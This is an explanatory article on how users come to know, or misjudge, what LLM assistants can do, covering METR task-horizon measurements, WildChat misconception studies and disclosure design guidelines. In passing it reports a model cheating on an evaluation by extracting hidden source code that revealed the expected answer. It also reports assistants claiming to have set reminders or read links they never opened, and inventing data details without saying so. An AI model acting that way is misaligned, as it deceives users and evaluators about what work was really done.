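# Making an AI system's capabilities and limits clear to its users

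## Why people must know what a system can do before they can say what they want from it

Making an AI system's capabilities and limits clear to its users is a problem in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to make that easier. The problem is most severe for assistants built on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text and respond to requests in ordinary language. A photo editor lists its functions in menus, but an LLM assistant mostly shows an empty text box, where people can ask for a poem, a summary of a contract or a working program. What they think of typing there depends on what they believe the system can do.

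*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who types "Write a TODO app" to a coding assistant, asking for a program that keeps a to-do list. The request doesn't specify the programming language, the platform the app should run on or the features it should have. If the assistant makes these choices, the user may get an app they would never have chosen. To make the choices themselves, the user has to notice that they exist and have some idea of which options the assistant can provide.

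### From choosing operations to describing outcomes

The standard account of what makes a system hard to use comes from Donald Norman, who wrote *The Design of Everyday Things*. He described two gulfs between a person and a machine. The gulf of execution is the difficulty of working out what input will produce the result the person wants. The gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of working out, from what the machine displays, what state it is in and whether that is the state the person wanted. Someone who codes a TODO app by hand meets the gulf of execution when they look for the command that saves a list item to disk, and the gulf of evaluation when the program halts with an error message they cannot understand.

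Both gulfs assume that the user picks operations: delete this word, open that page, draw a line from here to there. Designers narrow the gulf of execution with icons and menus, which display affordances. An affordance is a use that a thing makes possible, and a perceived affordance is one the user believes is there, rightly or not. (Terry and colleagues use "affordance" more narrowly, for the part of an interface that signals the use.)

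With an LLM assistant, the user describes an outcome and leaves the operations to the system. This description is the specification. Database query languages, which predate LLMs, also let a programmer state a result without the steps, but they have a fixed grammar that anyone can look up. A menu lets users carry out commands and shows them which commands exist, while the assistant's text box only lets them carry out commands.

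### Agreeing on what, how and whether

AI researchers use "alignment" for the goal of getting AI systems to produce the outcomes people intend, without bad side effects. Terry and colleagues apply the term to a single exchange between a user and a system, and divide alignment according to the steps of that exchange.

*Specification alignment* is agreement on what to produce. If the user asks, "Write a TODO app", the assistant might reply that it will write an app in JavaScript and HTML that can add and delete items, and the user can then object that they wanted a phone app. *Process alignment* is agreement on how to produce it, such as which code libraries and coding style to use. *Evaluation alignment* concerns how the user checks the result. The assistant might run the app in a sealed test environment so that the user can try it, or comment the code so that the user can follow it. Trying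 the app and following the code are different kinds of checks, because a person can verify that an app deletes items without understanding its code.

Specification alignment requires the system to understand what the user wants and the user to understand what the system can do. Terry and colleagues give the example of a user who requests code in a programming language that was absent from the model's training data. Rewording the request won't help. The user needs a warning that the assistant cannot write in that language, so that they can decide what else to ask for. A milder case is the "describe" command in the image generator Midjourney, which takes a picture and returns four text prompts that describe it. The command teaches the user how to write prompts for the model without changing the model itself.

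The user and the system don't have to agree on everything before work starts. Code takes little effort to generate, so it may be quicker to let the assistant write a to-do app and then correct it than to negotiate a specification. When an action is costly, dangerous or impossible to undo, Terry and colleagues want the user to be able to check how the system has interpreted the request before it acts.

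They also doubt that designers can ever fully explain a system's abilities to users, whereas Norman thought good design could close the gulfs he described. A very general system may have countless uses, including some its developers did not train for or foresee, in which case nobody can give the user a complete and correct account of what it can do. This argument is theoretical, and it allows for partial accounts that are good enough for a given task.

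### The gulf of envisioning

Norman broke interaction into seven stages, the first three of which are having a goal, forming an intention and choosing actions. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* that most interface researchers took the user's intention as given. The designer of a "Bold" button doesn't need to know why the user wants bold text. But when the user's only action is to state an intention, forming that intention becomes the hard part.

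Subramonyam and colleagues call this difficulty the gulf of envisioning, the distance between a person's initial intention and a prompt that accounts for what the model can do with it. To cross the gulf, users have to imagine how the task will unfold. That requires a mental model, a set of working beliefs about what the system can do and how it will respond. The researchers divide the gulf into three gaps.

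The name *capability gap* is slightly misleading. Subramonyam and colleagues introduce it as the problem of setting goals that the LLM can accomplish, but most of their discussion concerns users' failure to work out how their own task should go. Someone who types "Write a TODO app" may not have decided whether finished items should disappear or stay on the list crossed out, or whether the list should be saved when the browser closes. A person building the app by hand would run into each of these questions, but a person who hands the work to an LLM loses those reminders.

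The *instruction gap* is the gap between having an intention and expressing it in words that the model will interpret correctly. Suppose the user adds that the app should be "simple". That could mean few features, an uncluttered screen or short code that a beginner can read. Subramonyam and colleagues also warned that, with the models of the time, small changes in wording could produce very different outputs. But the ambiguity of "simple" would be a problem for any reader, including a human programmer.

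The *intentionality gap* appears when the user receives the result. A user who supplied only a goal has no plan to compare the result with, so they have trouble answering questions such as "Can the LLM do better?" This differs from Norman's gulf of evaluation, which comes from unclear feedback from the machine. The user may see clearly that the new TODO app adds and deletes items, but still cannot tell whether it is a good one because they never decided what a good one would be like.

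Instead of envisioning what they want in advance, people can ask, look at the answer and ask again. Subramonyam and colleagues accept that this is often sensible, since planning takes effort and a generic answer may be all they need. A short prompt is therefore poor evidence that its writer is confused. But the researchers argue against relying on iteration, because every round requires more reading and rewriting, and because people fixate on the first solution they see and polish it when they should be looking elsewhere. Fixation is plausible among LLM users, but the paper does not establish it. The evidence it cites comes largely from research on human design and problem solving, and the researchers tested no users themselves. They relied on cognitive theory, a close reading of three interfaces and a looser survey of twelve systems. Iteration also teaches users only about things they try.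 Someone who never thinks to request reminders that sync with a calendar will not find out whether the assistant could have built them.

In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) still count the gulf among the field's open problems, even though models have become much better since 2024 at responding sensibly to vague requests. They think narrowing it will take both interfaces that make models easier to guide and models that better understand their users.

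### "Can do" is a rate

What an LLM system can do is closer to a table of success rates than to the yes-or-no list implied so far. From here on, a capability is a kind of task that a deployed system, with the tools it has been given, can complete at a stated success rate. The capability boundary separates the tasks the system can do from those it cannot, and it moves with the success rate required. Reliability is how often the system succeeds at a task within its capabilities.

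The clearest numbers come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's central measure, the time horizon. METR gives an AI agent (a model with tools that works through a task over many steps) a large set of software tasks and estimates how long each one takes a human expert. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined likewise. Both measure the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent runs.

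In December 2025, METR used its original task suite to measure Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and found a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. A user who can accept failure half the time can therefore use the model for jobs of nearly five hours, while one who needs success four times in five can use it only for jobs of less than half an hour. The forum user tdo (2025) relayed a similar spread for OpenAI's GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*, with horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

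An average success rate can hide how consistently a system succeeds or fails on each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, which take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and gives mixed results on the rest. The outcome is therefore fairly consistent for most of these tasks, but the user does not know which ones GPT-5 can do. Trying again helps with the mixed third but not with the tasks that always fail.

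Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about LLMs, objects to the attention the 50% figure gets. He argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph with so low a bar does not address reliable performance at all. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that it expects the trend at higher success rates to resemble the trends it can measure. Both can be right, because METR's point concerns how fast the horizon grows, while a user deciding what to hand over today cares about how long it is now.

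The Opus 4.5 figures are already out of date. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the 50% horizon of its successor, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. Since May 2026, METR has marked any estimate above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated runs in which the model had cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Readers therefore need to know what counted as success before they can interpret a success rate.

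METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), moves to a broader set of tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, says that the new tasks are longer and more open-ended, and that models remain weaker on work that calls for judgment. For example, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

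Success rates in actual work are just as uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's coding agents were completing 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Success by kind of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve the company's models. These are a company's internal estimates about its own product, but such a wide range within one laboratory suggests that a new user would learn little from being told that a system "can do research tasks."

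METR's time horizons are also an imperfect guide to how a system will handle a user's own requests, because they measure performance on tasks that someone has already specified. The tasks in METR's suite are self-contained and well specified, with clear criteria for success. "Write a TODO app", as typed, would not qualify. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what task needs doing, and that goals change along the way.

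### What the user may be missing

A person who types "Write a TODO app" and stops there may be short of quite different things.

A user may not know what is possible. They might love a list that their whole household can edit from several phones, but ask for a toy version because they assume that is all an assistant can produce. Or they might assume too much and expect an app that is ready for thousands of customers. Accurate information about the system's capability and reliability would change what they ask for.

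People may lack a *settled preference*, meaning they haven't ranked the possible outcomes. For example, a user may know that the assistant could build either a shared list or a private one but never have considered which they would like. A better description of the assistant will not settle that. People often work out their preferences only while choosing, which psychologists call preference construction, so they may need to see a version or two before they can decide.

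Users may also not know *how to express* what they want. For example, they may know that an app must work on a train with no signal but not realise that they have to say so. If the system learns from clicks and corrections as well as words, users also have to guess what it will infer from their clicks and corrections. That depends on the system's preference model, which is its built-in assumption about how people's choices follow from what they want.

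The first lack, not knowing what the system can do, usually comes before the other two because people rank only the options they believe they have. There are exceptions, since people do ask for things they think unlikely and learn from a good refusal or a surprising success. But the three lacks call for different help, even though the request looks the same in every case. A list of features helps someone who underestimated the assistant, but it mostly gives someone who can't decide between a shared list and a private one more options to choose between.

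## Why users misjudge what a system can do

People both overestimate and underestimate what AI systems can do. One person pastes a link into an assistant that cannot open links. Another never asks for a chart because two years ago an assistant refused to draw one. Both mistakes have several causes, starting with the text box.

### A text box accepts any request

A chat assistant answers an unknown command with a friendly sentence instead of the error message a command-line program would give. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) reports five conversations in which a user seemed to be trying to reset the session, usually by typing only "clear". The assistant had no such command but never told the users so. One of its replies began "Understood!" and offered further help. The users carried on, typically with a new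 task, and some may have believed that the assistant had forgotten the old one.

Users misjudged what conversational systems could do before LLMs existed. For *Like Having a Really Bad PA* (2016), Luger and Sellen interviewed 14 regular users of voice assistants, most of whom used Siri. Half of them did not know what their assistant could do, which left them either overwhelmed by the possibilities or convinced that it could do very little. One participant said, "The things it can do are so broad that I just feel lost." All but one had started by playing with the assistant, for instance by asking for jokes. Jokes were a misleading sample, because the developers had built in humorous responses to particular phrases. Some users then expected the assistant to respond just as well to practical requests and were less forgiving when it didn't.

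Siri had a limited set of functions, which Apple could have listed, but nobody can write a complete list for an LLM. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) points out that many of the jobs people give these models have no benchmark, or standard set of test questions. A business owner who wants help answering client emails, for example, will find no published score for that and has to try a few emails and extrapolate.

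### Products that look alike have different tools

An assistant's abilities also depend on what its provider has connected to the model. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, explains that the same model can support very different systems, depending on the tools, instructions and stored memory around it. Two assistants may have the same model and nearly identical text boxes, yet only one can search the web.

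Even a single product's capabilities can change. O'Brien and colleagues recount that OpenAI gave GPT-4 a tool for running Python code in 2023, first as an option for paying subscribers and later by default. For a while, whether a user could reasonably ask it to "run this code" depended on their subscription.

The researchers looked for such mistakes in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with a free chatbot that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024. The chatbot's configuration is public, so the researchers knew that it could not browse the web, run code, receive files, produce anything except text or remember earlier conversations.

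They took 11,429 English-language conversations containing Python code and used language models to flag those in which a user might be assuming the assistant had an ability it lacked. People then read every flagged conversation. After duplicates and conversations partly in other languages were removed, 450 of the remaining 754 contained at least one request that assumed a missing ability. Four kinds of request made up most of them. The last column counts each IP address as one user, which is only approximate.

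| Ability the user presupposed | Conversations | Share with an explicit refusal | Share of users who did it again in another conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | 221 | 25.3% | 18% |
| Calculating like a calculator | 85 | 25.9% | 9% |
| Running code | 84 | 35.7% | 10% |
| Producing images, audio or other non-text output | 62 | 62.9% | 0% |

The rest were rare: memory of earlier conversations (8), access to the user's computer (7), knowledge of software released after the model's training (6) and the "clear" command (5).

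In many of the web requests, users offered a link as reference material, such as the documentation for a code library. In others, users wanted a program that would extract data from a particular page. The assistant could not see the page's internal labels, which such a program has to refer to, so it typically made them up.

The 450 conversations are about 4% of those screened. This is a minimum, because the flagging models may have missed cases and the researchers counted only eight kinds of mistake that they could recognise with some confidence. They left out, for example, the possible belief that an assistant can test whether a program "works", because the annotators couldn't agree on what users meant by "works". In an earlier random sample of 500 conversations, the researchers used a longer list of mistakes and found that 50 conversations showed evidence of at least one.

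A prompt is also only indirect evidence of what a user believes a chatbot can do. Someone may paste a link to see what happens, or copy in a whole homework sheet without considering which parts the chatbot could do. The researchers marked 79 of the 450 conversations as possible coursework. WildChat's users were also probably more technical than the general public, since the chatbot was hosted on Hugging Face, a site for AI developers.

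The study's list of missing abilities is dated, because many assistants can now browse the web and run code. But users who switch between products still have to work out which tools each one has.

### Replies that hide the mistake

A mistaken request does little lasting harm if the reply corrects it, so O'Brien and colleagues also examined the assistant's replies. They searched for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I don't have access to", and found an explicit refusal in 138 of the 450 conversations (30.7%). The search missed softer acknowledgements, so the true share of corrections is probably somewhat higher.

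Other replies gave the user less information about what the assistant could do. Sometimes the assistant did the task but added a caveat, such as a warning that a data-extraction program might need adjusting to fit the real page. Sometimes it did a different task, as when a user asked for 56 to the power of 79, times 9,206, and received a Python script. Several people who got scripts instead of answers kept asking for the number.

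The assistant also attempted many calculations without saying how it reached the results. One user, apparently doing homework, asked for the effective temperature of the Earth. The assistant answered about 0.6 kelvin, when the usual answer for those inputs is around 255 kelvin, and the user went on to the next problem.

In the most misleading replies, the assistant acted as if it had done what the user asked when it had not. In one, it confirmed that it had set a reminder for a phone call two days later. In another, it listed "key points" from a linked documentation page but described a different method from the one on the page. Some users objected, while others gave no sign of having noticed.

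When an assistant makes up details to comply with a request, it can even mislead users about their own work. One user asked for a program to read a weather dataset from a link. The assistant couldn't open the file, so it guessed that there would be columns for month, day and hour, but the file had a single column combining date and time. When the program failed, the assistant told the user to check that the dataset had loaded correctly and contained those columns, without admitting that it had guessed their names.

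Explicit corrections appeared in 25.3% of the conversations about web access, compared with 62.9% of those about images and other non-text output. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because an assistant can easily write a plausible summary of a page it has never read, but can't fake a picture in text.

The comparison is not entirely fair. For images, calculations and code, but not for web access, the researchers excluded conversations in which the user seemed content with a Python script. This left proportionally more refusals in the first three groups. The filter can't explain the whole gap, though, because calculation requests went through the same filter as image requests and had a refusal rate of only 25.9%. Calculations, like web summaries, are easy to fake in text.

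### Ability is less even than people expect

A user who knows exactly which tools an assistant has may still misjudge it, because its success can differ sharply between tasks that look equally hard. Vafa and colleagues give examples from Llama-2 70B, a model Meta released in 2023. The model correctly worked out what share of extra income consumers would spend, but got a short arithmetic expression wrong. It also tracked players swapping positions in a soccer match, but failed on an almost identical question about the same three players.

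These particular errors are old, and current models would probably avoid them. But much stronger models are still uneven. Among METR's tasks of similar length, GPT-5 consistently succeeded at some and consistently failed at others.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports an experiment on what participants believed about themselves, other people and AI agents. Participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, and kept expecting this after seeing evidence against it. They also tended to overestimate the agents' performance relative to their own.

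It is reasonable to expect a human colleague who can do a hard task to manage easier ones in the same field. An accountant who can explain a tax treaty can almost certainly add up a column of figures, so nobody checks the addition. If people assume the same of an LLM, an impressive answer about the treaty will make them trust its addition more than they should.

### Judging an LLM by the standards for a person

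Vafa and colleagues formalised this kind of extrapolation as the human generalisation function. It takes a question *x′*, the answer that a model *f* gave to it, and another question *x*, and returns a person's belief that *f* will answer *x* correctly, written *b(x | x′, f)*.

The beliefs matter because users decide which questions to hand over. An ordinary benchmark measures a model on a fixed set of questions. Vafa and colleagues instead weight each question by how likely people are to give it to that model:

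performance in use = Σ *h(x | f)* · *t(x, f(x))*

Here *h(x | f)* is the probability that the user gives question *x* to model *f*, and *t* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Improving the model raises *t*, but it may also change *h*, because users give harder questions to a model that impresses them.

In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, and the user realises this and gives it only arithmetic. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, a gap no one would expect in a human mathematician. The user sees the second model do some advanced work, concludes that it can do all mathematics, and gives it all three kinds of question. If the three come up equally often, the second model is right only two times in three, while the first is right every time, even though the second can answer everything the first can.

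The second model also gives the user twice as many correct answers, so whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm the wrong answers do and how easily the user can spot them.

An online survey measured people's real beliefs about LLMs, using questions from 79 tasks. Each respondent estimated how likely an LLM was to answer a question correctly, then saw an LLM's answer to a different question and could revise the estimate. The survey produced 18,972 such judgements.

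For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed a pattern. BERT, a small language model from 2018, was trained to predict which pairs would change someone's belief. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, it picked the one that did about 81% of the time. A rule based only on whether the first answer was right did so 60% of the time.

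Wrong answers changed people's beliefs more often than right ones did. On random pairs, BERT's estimate of the chance of a revised belief averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Difficulty seems to matter too. In one of the paper's examples, people reasoned in a way that would make sense for a human student: a correct answer to an easy question about colour did little to raise their confidence about a hard chemistry question, but an incorrect answer made them more likely to revise it.

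Vafa and colleagues then compared eight LLMs, using BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs. A model scored well if people would trust it on questions it got right and distrust it on those it got wrong. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569 out of 1, for a user who delegates whenever success seems more likely than not. It scored lowest, at 0.379, for a user who delegates only when at least 99% sure of success, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored 0.392. The researchers conclude that larger models can give users false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

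The survey supports that conclusion only weakly. The gap at the 99% threshold is small, and GPT-4 still came first at 90%. The beliefs were predictions of what someone would think after seeing a single answer, and nobody in the study delegated anything. The survey much better supports the more modest claim that people extrapolate from an LLM's answers in regular ways, which may not match the LLM's real abilities.

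People also instruct LLMs as if they were human. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) watched people without AI training try to improve a chatbot by editing its written instructions. The participants drew on their experience of instructing other people and expected the chatbot to follow a plain description of what they wanted. When it didn't, they tended to conclude that it couldn't, though a different instruction would often have worked. They also tried changes as they occurred to them, without testing systematically, and generalized from too few examples.

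The study used models from before ChatGPT. Current models follow plain instructions far better, so fewer users will run into a failure that rewording the prompt would fix. Those who do can still mistake a problem with their wording for a limit of the system, and then they have no reason to try again.

### Users who ask for too little

Users who underestimate a system leave much less evidence than users who overestimate it. A chat log shows that an assistant couldn't open a link, but it doesn't show that a user had a spreadsheet and never mentioned it because they assumed the assistant couldn't handle it. The method O'Brien and colleagues used can only find people who expected too much.

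The voice-assistant users Luger and Sellen interviewed usually gave up on a task after two to six failures. One man tried several times to book cinema tickets through Siri and then stopped asking. Another participant, who had largely abandoned her assistant, said she "gave it the benefit of the doubt" before deciding it was "always going to be rubbish". After an assistant failed at complex tasks, users often kept it only for very simple ones, such as setting reminders.

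Some of these people had expected too much at first, and participants with less technical knowledge tended to have higher hopes. When tasks failed, they were more likely to decide that the assistant could not learn, and they experimented less afterwards. More technical users were more forgiving and tried other wordings. Expecting too much at first can therefore lead a user to underestimate the system later, and companies that oversell their assistants may be encouraging this.

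Users' opinions also depended on how well the technology happened to work for them. Four of the five women interviewed found that their assistant could not reliably recognise their voice, so their low opinion of it was accurate at the time. Several participants who knew of software updates thought recognition had improved afterwards, but were unsure whether they were imagining it. Someone who had stopped using the assistant would not have found out whether it had improved.

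A user's correct belief about a system's limits can become an underestimate as systems improve. WildChat's users learned from a refusal that their chatbot could not draw, which was true at the time. Many assistants can now make images, so if one of those users has asked only for text ever since, they may be missing a capability they could use. A refusal is evidence about the system on that day, and few users have any reason to check again later.

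The pattern that Vafa and colleagues found in wrong answers can also lead users to underestimate a model. An uneven model's failures are a poor guide to its limits, so a user who doubts its chemistry after it fails an easy question may be dismissing something it does well. The researchers' examples focus on the opposite error, misplaced trust after a correct answer, but their formula counts both, because a user also gets less from a model by not asking it questions it would have answered correctly.

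General theories of what LLMs are can have a similar effect. Lin discusses the slogan that LLMs are "just autocomplete", which is partly true because developers first train these models to predict the next piece of text. But a person who takes it to describe the finished product, and not just the training, may never ask an assistant to search a database or run a calculation, even when it has the tools to do so. Lin's argument is conceptual and includes no new data on users, so we can't tell from it how common this is.

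### Whether practice corrects the mistakes

One objection is that people will learn what a system can do through use, just as most people get by with search engines even though few read a manual first. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that research has paid too little attention to this kind of learning.

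The objection has some support. In Luger and Sellen's interviews, people who used their assistant at least daily became more successful with it. They learned which commands worked, and each success encouraged them to look for others. One enthusiast looked online for what Siri could do and tested it deliberately. He told Siri who his parents were, checked that it had their addresses, and got it to remind him to call his mother when he arrived at his father's house.

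Only two of the 14 participants described themselves as serious users, and both had a strong reason to make the effort. Success may also have led to more use rather than resulted from it, since people whose assistant understood them from the start had more reason to keep using it.

Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* observed AI agents at work but did not develop a full picture of the agents' particular strengths and weaknesses. Seeing more results does not help much if the observer treats each one as a sign of overall ability.

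O'Brien and colleagues offer a more specific answer, based on the repeat rates in their logs. People at 144 internet addresses assumed the system had web access. Twenty-six of those addresses had more than one such conversation, and together they accounted for nearly half of all the web-access conversations. The 62 conversations about images and other non-text output came from 62 different addresses. One reading is that people correct themselves when they can see the failure. A missing picture is obvious, while a made-up summary of a web page looks just like a real one to someone who hasn't read the page.

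The researchers acknowledge that another explanation fits the logs equally well. People who wanted pictures may have left for a different service, while those who received convincing fabrications had a reason to come back. An internet address also only roughly identifies a person. To settle the matter, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and ask them what they believe.

Trying again helps little when the user doesn't know what was wrong with the request. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared two explanations for why beginning students struggle to get working code from LLMs: that they lack the technical vocabulary, or that they don't realise how much information the model needs. Content mattered more than wording. A student can therefore rephrase an incomplete request five times without supplying the missing detail.

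Experienced professionals can also misjudge how much AI tools help them. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed the tools had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They could not see how long the same task would have taken without AI, so their daily work would not have exposed the error.

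The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025 and provides little evidence about current ones. METR's follow-up suggested a speed-up, but many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, and some held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most. This made the new estimate unreliable and probably too low.

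## Describing what the system can do

People often don't learn what a system can do by using it, so its maker can try telling them. A disclosure is any statement to users about what a system can do, cannot do or often gets wrong. It can be a sentence on the opening screen, a row of example requests, a hundred-page report or the product's name.

### Microsoft's guideline

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condenses more than 20 years of research and industry advice into 18 guidelines for designers of AI products. Guideline 1 is "Make clear what the system can do". Guideline 2 covers how well the system does it.

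Microsoft's *Make clear what the system can do* gives the example of a fitness tracker that counts steps for people who walk or run. A buyer might expect it to track cycling too. Microsoft calls this a domain mismatch, because the buyer expects the same kind of task in an area the tracker doesn't cover. Expecting the tracker to measure sleep quality is a task mismatch, because that is a different kind of task.

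Users of LLM assistants make both mistakes. Asking for code in a programming language the model never learned is a domain mismatch, and pasting a link into a chatbot with no web access is a task mismatch. A designer who considers only one of these mistakes may write a description that doesn't prevent the other. A cyclist who reads "Counts your steps when you walk or run" should realize that the product isn't meant for cycling, but a user who wants sleep tracking can only infer that it's missing because the description doesn't include it.

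Microsoft lists five design patterns that designers can combine to follow the guideline: write a short introduction, demonstrate possible inputs, show a set of outputs, expose the system's controls, and explain why the system did what it did. A coding assistant could describe in one line the kinds of program it writes, show a sample request, display a gallery of finished apps, offer a menu of programming languages, and explain why it chose JavaScript.

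### Introductory text

The most direct test of Guideline 1 is in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2023), which reports a separate experiment for each of the 18 guidelines. Participants read about two fictional products, one that followed the guideline and one that violated it.

In the Guideline 1 experiment, both products had a "Presenter Coach" that gives feedback while the user rehearses a talk. One introduced the coach with a general promise to help improve the user's presentation style. The other listed what the feedback would cover: speaking speed, filler words such as "um", and inappropriate words such as "damn". Half the participants read that the coach worked well most of the time, and the other half read that it worked well only sometimes. Everyone rated both products on seven-point scales and then chose between them.

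Of the 64 people who passed the attention check, 55 (86%) preferred the product with the specific description, and 19 gave its specificity as their reason. But the specific text had only small effects on people's ratings of how secure and certain they expected to feel and how well they thought the product performed. None of the differences in ratings was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of measures.

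Some participants also took the specific description to mean that the product could do more, although Li and colleagues had tried not to overstate anything. Twelve people preferred this description because they expected more detailed feedback. The researchers conclude that designers have to balance a clear description against the risk of overstating what the system can do.

The experiment shows that people like specific descriptions, but not that they understand them. Nobody used either coach, and the rating questions didn't test what participants thought the coaches could do. One question that might have tested understanding is whether the coach would comment on the slides.

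*Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans* (Anderson, Li and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed data from 16 of the experiments to see whether the guidelines served some people better than others. The analysis covered 1,016 participants who had also completed a questionnaire on five problem-solving styles: attitude to risk, confidence with computers, reasons for using technology, whether they gather information thoroughly or selectively, and whether they learn step by step or by tinkering. The study split participants at the median for each style and found 112 patterns of difference between the groups. In 95 of them, the lower ratings came from people at the end of the scale that includes the risk-averse, the less confident and the step-by-step learners.

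Only three of the 112 significant results came from the Guideline 1 experiment, and they concerned confidence with computers and how people gather information. In two of the three, the specific description helped both groups but helped one more. Chance could easily have produced all three, because each experiment allowed up to 100 comparisons (five styles, ten questions and two products) and the researchers did not correct for multiple tests when counting significant results. A list of features may well suit thorough readers better than skimmers, but this experiment is weak evidence for that.

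Presenter Coach gives feedback on three things, so its designer can list them all. The provider of an LLM assistant can't list everything the assistant can do, but it can list the assistant's tools. A line such as "This chatbot cannot open links" on the opening screen would have addressed the mistake in nearly half of the conversations O'Brien and colleagues collected, provided the users read it.

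### Example prompts and suggested actions

Many chat products display a few sample requests that the user can click or edit. A good sample, such as "Write a phone app for a shopping list that my family can edit and that works offline", can show someone about to type "Write a TODO app" that the assistant can build phone apps, that a shared list is possible, and how much detail to include.

Cohoon (2026), a user experience researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, borrows the designer Emily Campbell's term "wayfinders" for tools that help people write a first prompt. They include nudges, which show available actions, and follow-up questions, which collect missing details. Cohoon recommends them because the researchers and technologists she interviewed were tired of rewriting prompts. She wants interfaces to guide people through a request so that they don't have to provide every necessary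 detail on the first try.

Examples are a poor guide to a system's limits because its makers choose requests that work. A user who clicks on a sample request for a travel plan learns that the assistant can write one, but not whether it can check that the hotel has a room available. Siri's jokes misled early users about its limits in the same way.

Examples might also narrow what people ask for. *Trapped by Expectations* (2025) examined functional fixedness, the tendency to see a thing only in terms of its familiar use, among people who searched for information with an LLM chatbot. Frequent ChatGPT users varied their prompts more than infrequent users, who may have known less about what it could do. People with long experience of search engines were also less likely to try other wordings. If newcomers stick to their first idea of how to use a chatbot, a well-chosen example could give them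 a better idea, or they could stick to the example instead. The study compared existing groups of users, so it cannot show which is more likely. It also cannot show that practice makes people experiment more, since people who like to experiment may use ChatGPT more.

Experiments on suggested prompts have also measured other outcomes. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership when Writing* (2025) studied how far people feel that a text written with AI is their own. Its 30 participants wrote with an AI system that offered suggestions for their prompts, and they could not submit a prompt until at least one suggestion had appeared. A feeling of ownership matters to writers, but it does not show whether they have learned anything about what else the system could write.

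### Visible controls

Controls show users some of what a system can do, which a text box alone does not. A switch labelled "Search the web" shows that the assistant can search and whether it will do so now. Cohoon also recommends sliders and similar settings, which let users limit what the system does without having to find the right words.

In another experiment, on Guideline 7, Li and colleagues found some evidence that people want such controls. They described two products with a feature that suggests slide layouts. Only one had a button for requesting suggestions when none appeared automatically. Of 60 participants, 58 preferred the product with the button, and 33 of them said they liked being able to request help themselves. Participants were again judging products from descriptions.

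Designers can only add controls for uses they foresee, and a control for every use would bring back the crowded menus that the text box replaced. Controls also show little about how difficult a task the assistant can handle. A "Run code" button looks the same whether the assistant can handle only a ten-line script or a whole accounting system.

### Reminders when a limit is reached

*Show capabilities and limitations*, by the design studio Projects by IF, advises designers to state the most important limits before first use and to remind people of a limit when they reach it. It warns that clumsy wording can reduce confidence in a feature and that finding the right amount of information takes research. It cites YouTube, Grammarly and Claude as examples but reports no test of whether their users ended up better informed.

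A reminder has an advantage over a notice on the opening screen because it arrives when the user needs it. A person who reads "cannot open links" on Monday may have forgotten by Thursday, when they paste one in. But to give a reminder, the product has to detect that the user has reached a limit. This is easy when the limit is a missing tool. Ordinary software can check whether a message contains a web address and whether the assistant has a browser, and display a notice if it doesn't. Detection is much harder when the assistant has every tool it needs but the job is too difficult, because the difficulty may not become apparent until the work has failed.

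Reminders don't help people who ask too little of a system, because they never run into a limit. They need to hear what has changed. Under Guideline 18, designers should tell users when a system adds or updates a capability, and 61 of 68 participants preferred the product that did so.

### Metaphors

Some disclosures list no tasks. When a company calls its product an assistant, a copilot or a companion, for example, it invites people to infer the product's abilities from a role they already know.

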